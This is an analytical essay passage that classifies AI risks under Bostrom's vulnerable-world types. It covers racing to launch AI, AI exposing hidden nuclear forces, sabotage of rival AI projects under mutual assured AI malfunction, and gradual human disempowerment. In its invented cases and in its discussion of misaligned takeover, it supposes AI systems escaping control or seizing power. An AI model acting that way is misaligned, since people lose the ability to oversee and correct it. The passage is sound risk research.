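A race can have the incentives of a Type-2 vulnerability and still fall short of Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation, and neither the model nor the experiment measures how bad a disaster would be. The best available survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers severity only partly. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in rating the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository. "Competitive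 dynamics" received a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list.

On average, the experts put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent if organisations and governments carried on as they were. If these took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the figure fell to 7 per cent, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts may think competition is unusually easy to manage, or the drop may be large because the first estimate was high. Saeri and his co-authors acknowledge that their study can't separate the two explanations. They also left "pragmatic" largely undefined, so the experts may have pictured different policies.

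In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is more than a thousand times as many deaths. The 16.6 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a race will devastate civilisation, and anyone who cites it to support a Type-2a label should say so.

The study is more useful on incentives. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, but judged users and the public most vulnerable. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Economic reasoning predicts this risk externality, but that doesn't show what any particular company has done.

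Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 large listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. None of the 100 largest mentioned competitive dynamics, although 13 of them develop general-purpose AI. Of those 13, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. But failing to mention a risk is weak evidence of recklessness, because a company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it. The sample also excludes several leading developers that aren't publicly traded.

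In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give further evidence of corner-cutting. They note that OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence in 2024, and cite a report that the company never gave the team the 20 per cent of its computing power it had pledged. They also note that OpenAI has opposed particular regulations by arguing that they would damage America's prospects in a race with China.

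There is also evidence of restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. OpenAI's framework commits it to halting development of a model that reaches its "critical" level of danger until strong enough safeguards are in place. Meta's framework also calls for stopping development at the "critical" level, and for not releasing a model that reaches the "high" level below it. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models had reached a dangerous threshold.

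Extra safeguards take a company time and money, so these cases count somewhat against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice, but they don't show that the incentive is absent. A Type-2a vulnerability can exist while people resist it, and a company may find it easier to delay one model by a few weeks than to stop for a year while a rival catches up. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to check, before a model is released, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

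Even a short delay can matter, though. Bostrom finds the excuse that someone else will build a dangerous technology anyway weak, because a developer has at least some influence on when it arrives. If the technology adds to the danger every month until defences exist, delaying it by a month reduces the total danger.

### Is racing really in a developer's interest?

Some critics doubt that racing benefits even the racer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They start with the argument that a country should race because AGI would let the winner dominate everyone else. They represent this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They then lower the payoff when both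 sides race, because of the dangers. They also lower the payoff from racing alone, because a small lead may not bring domination and a rival could steal the technology or sabotage the project.

| Your payoff when | Neither races | Only you race | Both race | Only your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing's supporters are right | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

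With the second set of numbers, racing brings no advantage if the rival holds back. Each side would then have a reason to race only if it feared that the other would, which makes the race a problem of trust.

But these payoffs only just support that conclusion. In the second row, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race would justify racing. Trust can have much effect only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 2.5, for example, a country would do better to race only if it thought its rival had more than a one-in-three chance of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact figures seriously, and they expect cooperation to bring further benefits, which would make restraint more attractive. They also think human extinction might be much worse than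 losing to a rival. In that case, racing could be a mistake even if the rival were certain to race.

Other models support different views. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that pauses loses relative power immediately, while the danger from misaligned AI comes later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. It finds that the same firms could end up either pacing themselves or racing. In the pacing outcome, tied firms pause as long as their AI isn't too far ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once it is too far ahead. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but doesn't rule out racing.

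Whether a race is a dilemma or a trust problem matters a great deal for what might stop it, but less for its type. Bostrom's model case of Type-2a, "safe first strike", is largely a problem of trust, and well-coordinated developers would hold back in either version of the race. The two versions differ in how strong the incentive to race is and how much it depends on beliefs, so an analyst who uses the Type-2a label should state what probability a developer must assign to its rival racing before racing becomes its better option.

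Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. They feared that talk of a race could start one. Their description may already be out of date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. He would have less reason to ask for this if Anthropic could slow down alone without losing much.

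#### Arms races as an ordinary market failure

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that expects AI to develop much like earlier technologies, is sceptical in a different way. It accepts that companies may compete by neglecting safety, but treats this as an old problem with familiar solutions. American steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and clothing manufacturers all once competed this way, because much of the harm fell on workers and customers, who couldn't easily judge the danger. The essay argues that these races ended once regulation made the companies pay for the harm.

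The essay's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was preparing to close. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay concedes that social media has gone less well. It is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than that a car did, so companies have faced lighter consequences for neglecting safety.

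The essay argues that a similar race between countries is unlikely, because a country that adopts unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. It compares nuclear weapons, which led to an arms race, with nuclear power, which didn't.

Bostrom could accept most of this. Steamboat companies also imposed risks on others for profit, and they stopped when a domestic regulator with authority over all of them changed the rules. In the semi-anarchic default condition, there is no equivalent regulator at the international level. The main disagreement is about the size and location of the harm. If AI accidents are local and survivable, regulators can learn from each one, and a race has at most a smaller-scale version of the Type-2 incentives. If a single mistake could kill a large share of humanity, nobody would get a second chance, and a country couldn't keep the damage inside its own borders.

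The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is mainly about companies and governments that use AI, and says less about those racing to develop it. It also excludes military AI and treats catastrophic misalignment as speculative. So although it is a good argument against calling every AI race Type-2a, it doesn't settle the case in Bostrom's footnote. Rendall and colleagues think officials in such a race might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

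### Where Type-2a fits

The Type-2a label fits a race best when a few developers could each cause devastation alone, know there is a serious chance of it, and go ahead because they can't rely on the others to wait. Changing any of these details can change the type, as these invented cases show. The disaster kills two billion people in all but the last case.

| Case | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
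| A leader knows its AI has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and launches because a rival is a month behind. | Type-2a | Both would have waited if each had trusted the other. |
| Every developer tests an AI thoroughly, without any hurry, and all wrongly conclude that it is safe. | Type-0 | Coordination would not have stopped them. |
| Four developers conclude that a design is dangerous. A fifth sincerely disagrees and launches. | Probably Type-2a | The fifth would have stopped if bound by a joint decision. |
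| A developer with no rivals accepts a 10 per cent risk because the profits are enormous. | Type-2a, but not a race | The public bears most of the risk and has no say. |
| Thousands of firms save money by using slightly unreliable AI, and the failures add up. | Type-2b | No single firm makes a noticeable difference. |
| Chatbot makers rush out products that give bad financial advice. | None | The harm is far below the threshold. |

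Outsiders can't easily judge whether a developer sincerely believes its system is safe. Even a sincere developer under pressure may run fewer tests, find fewer problems and conclude that the system is safe. Bostrom says that Type-0 needs only normally responsible actors who go ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny, and a race may lower the amount people regard as ordinary. The analyst should therefore ask what the developer would have done with another year and no competitors. If it would have found the fault, competition helped cause the disaster and Type-2a fits better, even if nobody at the company believed they were gambling. Rendall and his co-authors also expect a race to encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for outsiders to point out what the developer had missed.

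The fifth developer's case is an example of what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. When several actors share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, and any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. The chance that at least one of them launches it is 41 per cent. If a launch required a majority vote, the chance would be under 1 per cent. This could happen without rivalry, and Rendall and his co-authors think that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. The Type-2a label is less certain here because the developer mainly wants to do good and has misjudged how. But the developer still has a reason to launch, and better coordination would probably have prevented the launch.

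Type-2b becomes more plausible as the number of actors grows and each one contributes less. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, so stopping one could noticeably change the danger, at least if it was in the lead. But millions of businesses may use those models. A single race can therefore include both patterns, with a few developers each taking large risks and many customers each taking small ones. An analyst should classify these separately, because a rule for the developers would do little to change how their customers behave.

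### What "accident" and "misalignment" would add

Someone sorting by cause could call the leader's disaster an accident. With the categories of Shah and colleagues, they could call it misalignment if the AI knew it was causing harm, or a mistake if it didn't. This distinction, which the Type-2a label leaves out, helps engineers decide whether to look for a system with the wrong goals or one that misunderstood its situation.

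Neither label explains why a developer launched an AI that it knew might be unsafe. A report that used only the label "misalignment" might recommend more alignment research, which the developer might then use to launch a more powerful system at the same level of risk. But research can also weaken the incentive to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage. In their model this means a higher *μ*, and raising it from 1 to 4 removed the risk entirely for two teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's. The technical problem and the incentive problem are therefore harder to separate than the two labels imply.

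"Misalignment" is also too narrow a label for the risks that a race increases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and takeover by misaligned AI is only one. The winner could keep full control of its AI and use it to dominate everyone else, which would be misuse. A country that expected to lose the race might start a war to prevent that. A series of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems that did just what each user asked. An organisation that classified the race as a misalignment risk could solve misalignment and still face the other four.

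A risk register could record both the cause and the incentive in one entry, such as "loss of control through misalignment, with Type-2a incentives to launch early". The entry should also name the developers, say how large a lead they have, and give the chance of disaster they are thought to be accepting. Someone who disagreed could then say whether they doubted the technical danger, the rivalry or the scale of the harm.

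## Classifying first-strike and sabotage incentives created by AI

A race to build advanced AI could also give states a reason to attack each other before anyone wins it. AI might help one state find another's hidden nuclear weapons, and the second state might then strike early because it doubted it could retaliate later. Or a state might attack a rival's AI project out of fear of what the rival would do with the finished system. People often discuss both dangers as problems of "strategic stability", which roughly means that neither side feels pressure to strike first. But the targets differ, a nuclear arsenal in the first case and a data centre in the second, and an analyst who treats the two dangers as a single risk will probably misclassify at least one.

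### How AI could expose hidden weapons

Nuclear states protect their ability to retaliate largely by hiding weapons in submarines and on mobile land launchers. AI would threaten that ability mainly by making better use of sensor data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains that drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and algorithms could combine the drones' images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. Horowitz also describes how a navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect missile submarines passing through. AI could also suggest where to search and make tracking more accurate. Task Force Ocean, run by the US Office of Naval Research, set out to collect ocean data and train algorithms that would track better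 than people do.

An attacker might not need to find every weapon. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon also considers missile defence and cyberattack. A state with an almost perfect missile defence could shoot down whatever its first strike missed. A state with a good enough cyberweapon could disable the weapons or cut the links that carry launch orders. All of these would reduce the retaliation an attacker expects, which is the main part of the cost *f* in the earlier strike calculation.

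### Why disarming a rival would still be hard

An attacker that could locate launchers would still have difficulty destroying them. Horowitz points out that it would have to track every launcher at once across a large country, pass the positions to its own forces and wait for their weapons to arrive, by which time the launchers would have moved. At sea, better algorithms would solve only part of the tracking problem. Undersea drones are small, carry little power and communicate poorly through water, and monitoring even the narrow passages would take a huge number of sensors.

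The attack would also have to work almost everywhere. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and submarines, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average five survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

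Five per cent of an arsenal can do far more than 5 per cent of the damage. If the state had 600 warheads spread evenly among its launchers, about 30 would be left, and it could aim them at its enemy's 30 largest cities. So if full retaliation makes *f* 90, retaliation with 30 warheads might still make it 60. With *m* at 100, a leader would then need to be more than 60 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a more exotic attack, in which tiny AI-guided drones set off small explosions to block missile launch mechanisms, and expects that even this could leave dozens of warheads usable.

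The assumption of independence could fail. One breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine at once, and one cyberattack might disable the whole network that carries launch orders, so the attacker would need a single success instead of a hundred. Fearon replies that the network would probably be lost only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States could also isolate their systems more thoroughly and keep randomised tables of codes on paper.

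Fearon expects the threatened state to respond by using decoys, hiding weapons in unexpected places and choosing its routes of attack at random. An AI couldn't predict those routes unless it could observe the random choice being made. One of Fearon's correspondents suggests that if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. The attacker could also never test a disarming strike under real conditions, so even a very capable AI would have little basis for estimating the chance of success. Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence of disarming a state with well-prepared forces.

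This argument is good for a large arsenal whose owner has time to adapt, but weaker for a small arsenal or a sudden change. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage argues that the Cold War balance took a long time to become fairly stable, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Some countermeasures are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a state could protect its missiles from hacking by programming them before launch to need no further contact, but then it might be unable to call them back.

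Rendall and colleagues compare humans who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas who wonder how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair reason to avoid certainty on either side of the argument, but it is no reason to think that a disarming strike would work.

### Confidence and automation

States may change their behaviour because they fear a disarming strike, even if nobody attempts one. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A confident state can wait to check whether an attack is real. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first few minutes has more reason to automate its warning systems, let commanders launch without further orders, or fire before the enemy's warheads land.

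The Soviet system Perimeter is a precedent from before modern AI. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Rendall and colleagues also mention this "dead hand" and think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

Horowitz thinks today's nuclear powers plausibly fit this pattern. The United States, which has reason to trust its submarines, declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. Russia believes its conventional forces are weaker than America's and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. It has shown interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo with a nuclear warhead. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by automation.

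But Russia is also an autocracy, and Horowitz separately suggests that autocrats might automate because they distrust their own soldiers. We can't tell from the Russian example which explanation is right. Horowitz acknowledges that militaries are at too early a stage in adopting AI for anyone to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability, so the argument about confidence is a prediction.

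If the prediction is right, doubts about retaliation can cause what look like technical accidents. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might remove officers like him to save time, or train them to trust the algorithm. If a false alarm then led to a launch, someone classifying risks by cause could reasonably call it an accident, but would also need to explain why nobody questioned the alarm.

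AI in warning systems could also make a hasty launch less likely, because faster detection might give leaders more time to think. Horowitz argues that insecure states are more likely to choose the dangerous uses of AI near nuclear weapons, not that every such use is dangerous.

### When the ability to disarm exists only in someone's mind

Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. The strike calculation shows how this could happen in the earlier case of two states whose submarines are in fact safe, where *f* is 90, *m* is 100 and the threshold is 90 per cent.

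Suppose one leader wrongly believes that a new AI system has located nearly all the rival's submarines. The leader thinks that *f* has fallen to 10, so the threshold appears to be 10 per cent. During a crisis, the leader puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. The expected loss then seems to be 20 from waiting and only 10 from striking, so the leader strikes. But the submarines are still hidden, and the rival uses them to retaliate. The attacker loses 90, instead of the 10 it would have lost if the system had really found them.

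Horowitz thinks this kind of overconfidence is most likely soon after a technology appears, when people tend to expect more of it than it can do. At that stage, militaries might think AI gives them an advantage in surveillance and take more risks in a crisis. Later they may trust it too little, and their expectations match its performance only after they gain experience with it.

A leader could also wrongly believe that the country's own submarines have been found. A first strike would still bring retaliation, so *f* stays at 90. But being struck first now looks worse, because the leader expects the country to have nothing left to retaliate or bargain with. If *m* rises from 100 to 150, the threshold falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The leader also has more reason to expect an attack, so *q*, the estimated chance of one, rises as the threshold falls. A false alarm that looks 70 per cent likely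 to be real would now justify a launch, though it would not have before.

This kind of fear affects the threshold less than overconfidence does, and it probably wouldn't start a war in quiet times. That fits Fearon's judgment that leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike just because their chances have improved, and that reciprocal fear in an intense crisis is the greater danger.

AI did not find any submarines in either example. Proof that the oceans were still opaque would have settled what the technology can do, but leaders might not know about the proof or believe it. This fits slightly awkwardly with Bostrom's definition, which describes a vulnerability as a level of technology, because here a rumour about technology might be enough. But his "safe first strike" scenario allows for mistaken beliefs, so the Type-2a label can stay. The case isn't Type-0, even though somebody has made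 a mistake, because leaders who could trust each other not to attack would have had no reason to act on that mistake. The classification should still record whose belief creates the incentive and whose weapons that belief is about.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

In the second mechanism, the feared weapon doesn't exist yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the worry that advanced AI might give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely across every kind of power. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a government that feared it might attack to stop a rival from gaining it, and might even accept a risk of nuclear war. Such an attack is preventive because it aims to stop a future shift in power, whereas the attacks in the strike calculation are pre-emptive because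 they aim to forestall an enemy that seems about to strike.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a strategy of deterrence through the threat of sabotage. As Mazarr summarises it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a superpower is in danger whether its rival loses control of a superintelligence or uses it to dominate everyone else. Each superpower will therefore act to stop a rival from racing ahead, and could do so by secretly corrupting the training of the rival's AI or physically damaging its data centres. If every state expects this response, none should dare to try to dominate the others.

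MAIM appeals to people worried about races because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a race speeds up AI development, while mutual deterrence slows it down on both sides. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses that logic, because the Cold War balance depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Under MAIM, vulnerable data centres are supposed to make the AI balance more stable, whereas vulnerable submarines would make the nuclear balance less stable.

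*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the narrow conditions under which the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development. States would need to see each other's AI projects clearly and be able to sabotage them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI in this scenario as medium, lower than in a national race, but the risk of war as high.

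#### Sabotage might fail, or work too well

Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point in that progress at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence quickly enough could also block the attack meant to stop it. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side anxiously watching the other for signs of a breakthrough.

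Delaney replies that a threat can deter without a clear red line. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the threat still deters it to some extent. Delaney adds that a saboteur could begin with cyberattacks and escalate only if those failed, which would leave time to negotiate. The computers used for advanced AI are also concentrated in relatively few places, though a determined developer could move them underground or spread its training across many sites.

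Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks, hired saboteurs and assassinations to missile strikes and, finally, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. The list suggests that the mildest attacks are the least likely to start a war but also the least likely to stop a well-defended project for long, while attacks that could stop it for years come close to being acts of nuclear war.

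Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI development by at least six months, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 per cent, the chance that it would then act at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The case where China acts and the United States doesn't back down matters more for classification, because escalation seems most likely there. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent for that case. These are one person's rough guesses, and most such confrontations might still stop short of nuclear war.

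#### What would make sabotage seem worthwhile

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep an AGI monopoly it already has than to stop another country from gaining one. A plausible explanation is that a country with AGI would expect to win more easily. MAIM focuses on the laggard's reasons for attacking the leader, so it may miss the more likely aggressor.

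A related RAND report, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, names four things that affect the risk of a preventive attack: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. A small change to the strike calculation can include all four. Let *m* now be what a state would lose if its rival gained a decisive advantage and used it, *q* the chance that this would happen, *f* the cost of sabotage, including the risk of escalation, and *σ* the chance that sabotage would prevent the loss. Sabotage pays when

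$$\sigma q m > f, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{f}{\sigma m}$$

Suppose *m* is 100. A cyberattack might cost 2 and have a 10 per cent chance of working, so it would be worthwhile once *q* was above 20 per cent. Missile strikes might have a 60 per cent chance of working but cost 30, because they risk a wider war, so they would be worthwhile only if *q* was above 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a state might try a low-cost attack that will probably fail before a high-cost one that will probably succeed.

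*q* depends entirely on the rival's beliefs. Patell and Guest list three things that America's rivals may be unsure of: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use it to threaten their survival. If a rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, *q* is only 12.5 per cent, and neither attack is worth making. If it gives each an 80 per cent chance, *q* is about 51 per cent, and both attacks are worth making, even though the AI itself could be the same in both cases.

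The rival's fear can also rest on a mistake about who controls the technology. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An AI company with no military plans could therefore contribute to the fear that leads to an attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides weak evidence that beliefs about AGI affect how willing people are to act. It describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to news about AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response. This evidence is weak because recommending a policy in an exercise is much easier than ordering an attack, and "more aggressive" need not mean violent.

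It does help explain a dilemma that Import AI raises. The RAND report finds that preventive attacks are most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, so telling them how powerful it could be might make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

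Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that a crisis there could turn into a war for several reasons at once.

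### Where the two mechanisms fit

The table applies the earlier tests to a first strike against hidden weapons and to sabotage of an AI project.

| Test | AI exposes hidden weapons | A state sabotages a rival's AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Can one actor devastate civilisation alone? | Yes, with a large enough arsenal | Not by disabling data centres |
| Would ordinary motives be enough? | Yes: fear of losing the ability to retaliate | Yes: fear of domination |
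| Would well-coordinated actors go ahead? | No | Usually not |
| Is the harm above Bostrom's threshold? | Yes, in a war between the largest nuclear powers | Only if it leads to such a war |
| Would most of the risk remain if one actor privately became more careful? | Yes: its rival would be just as afraid | It depends how many states might attack |
| Is it misuse or an accident? | Neither | Neither |
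| Type | Type-2a | Possibly Type-2a, through escalation |

The first mechanism is one of the clearest examples of a Type-2a vulnerability that AI could produce. It is also a structural risk, because AI changes the situation in which leaders make decisions. Neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes it well, since the tracking software works as designed and the navy using it may want only to defend itself.

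The classification also depends on the scale of destruction. If 30 surviving warheads hit 30 cities, they might kill tens of millions of people, far below Bostrom's threshold. Two states with small arsenals could therefore have Type-2a incentives without a Type-2a vulnerability, unless larger powers joined the war or it ruined harvests around the world.

Sabotage is harder to classify because it would lead to disaster only indirectly. Disabling a data centre would cost its owner a lot of money and perhaps delay its progress by a few months. To justify the Type-2a label, an analyst has to argue that the attack carries a serious risk of nuclear war. The harm is therefore probabilistic, and the number of attacks matters too. A cyberattack with a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war seems tolerable, but 100 such attacks would have a combined chance of almost 10 per cent if the risks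 were independent.

If two states could trust each other not to race, neither would need to sabotage the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition as a series of games and finds that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. But suppose one developer is about to launch an AI with a 30 per cent chance of killing billions, and nobody can persuade it to stop. Even a well-coordinated group of other countries might then choose sabotage, and the sabotage might reduce the total danger. This is why the table's answer to the coordination question is "usually not". A risk register needs separate entries for the reckless launch and the sabotage, since the sabotage could be a remedy for the launch.

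The single-actor test does not settle whether the risk of sabotage is structural. If China were the only country likely to attack American data centres, a private decision by its leaders not to do so would remove most of the risk. Delaney suggests that Russia may have even more reason than China to attack, because it has little hope of competing in AI. With several possible attackers, one government's restraint would reduce the risk less, and the case for calling it structural would be stronger.

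"Misuse" fits sabotage poorly because AI is the target of the attack and need not be used in it. "Accident" fits only partly, since a government might intend a limited strike but cause a war that nobody wanted. This could happen partly because AI data centres are so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that, as Delaney notes, an attack could seem more hostile than the attacker meant. A victim that already doubted its submarines were safe would be especially likely to see it that way. It might interpret the loss of its data centres as the first stage of a disarming strike, and a weak Type-2a incentive could become strong within minutes.

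## Classifying gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small decisions to let AI do what people used to do. This gradual disempowerment would not require anyone to seize power or any AI system to rebel. An AI race or a nuclear first strike would lead to disaster through a decision that someone could later point to, such as an order to launch, but gradual disempowerment would have no single decision like that. Each small decision could also be sensible for whoever makes it, which suggests a Type-2b vulnerability, although that label fits the beginning of the process better than the end.

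### The argument

The argument makes six claims:

1. The economy, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human labour and thinking.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
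4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people could lose any real ability to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even the ability to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

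The argument for gradual disempowerment relies heavily on the idea that societies serve people partly because they need them. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a dictator must worry whether soldiers will fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the economy, competition pushes companies to replace people with AI. A company that replaces its accountants with cheaper AI can lower its prices, and its rivals have to do the same or lose customers. Competition also pushes companies to let AI make decisions. If an AI can adjust prices every second, a manager who insists on approving each change makes the company slower than its competitors. People who lose their wages also lose influence as customers, since companies have little reason to make things for people who can't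 pay.

Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, and used AI for policing and administration, would have less reason to give its citizens a say. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about governments that depend on oil revenue. Culture also depends on people. An ideology that leaves its followers unable to work or feed themselves usually doesn't last, but that limit would weaken if AI did the work and produced much of what people read and watch.

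These pressures can pass from one system to another. A company that grows rich from automation can lobby for laws that favour automation, which make it richer still. A government with AI tools for influencing opinion could make it harder for citizens to organise against the loss of their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In an August 2025 interview, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave a personal estimate of a 70 to 80 per cent chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100.

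### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, although they may live better than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, they become less able to get what they need, and in the worst case can't survive.

Suppose people control all of an economy that produces 100 units a year. If it grows to 1,000 units and they control 20 per cent, their disempowerment is relative, because they have 200 units, twice as much as before, but do not control the other 800. If their share falls to 5 per cent, their disempowerment is also absolute, because they have 50 units, half of what they started with. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people need a lot of land, energy and food, and could be outbid for all three.

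People can let AI make decisions without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic way to get it back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. It also describes three forms of disempowerment that Bales set out in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment is closest to disenfranchisement, which could happen to people who are healthy, rich and content.

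### Where Type-2b fits

An insurance company might let AI settle its claims to save money. No single insurer could devastate civilisation by doing this, and none needs an unusual motive to do it. The same is true of a family that lets an AI assistant manage its savings, or a city that uses AI to decide who gets housing benefit. If Bostrom is right that a gain of less than 1 per cent of income could tempt half of humanity into a slightly harmful act, the savings from replacing whole departments would be more than enough to tempt organisations.

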